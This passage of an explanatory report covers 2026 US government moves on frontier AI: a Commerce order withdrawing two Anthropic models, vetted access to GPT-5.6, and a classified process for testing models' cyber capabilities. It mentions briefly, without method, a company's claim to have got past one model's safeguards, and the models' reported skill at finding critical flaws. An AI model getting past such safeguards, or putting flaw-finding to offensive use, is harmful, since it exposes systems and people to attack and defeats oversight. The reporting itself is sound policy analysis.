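The American government took the strongest action, and its reasons are the hardest to check. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily withdrew both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order.

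RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), a partisan site's summary of Axios' reporting, quotes an official's explanation for the controls. The official said that another company claimed to have got past Mythos' safeguards and that Anthropic had already declined to pause the release. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the controls to the model's reported ability to find critical flaws. Neither explanation involves a test of a whole attack. Officials would have had little reason to worry about a failed safeguard unless they already thought the model was dangerous. AISI's April result may have contributed to that belief, but this is speculation.

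Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. CAISI and AISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 only in late July, so those results can't have prompted either decision.

The US government was also setting up its own tests. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August. The order lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only among those to be consulted.

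The American government would probably have asked some of the offense questions without AISI or CAISI, but it would have kept the answers private. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the resulting framework in early August and declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model crosses the American threshold by finding flaws or by completing an attack.
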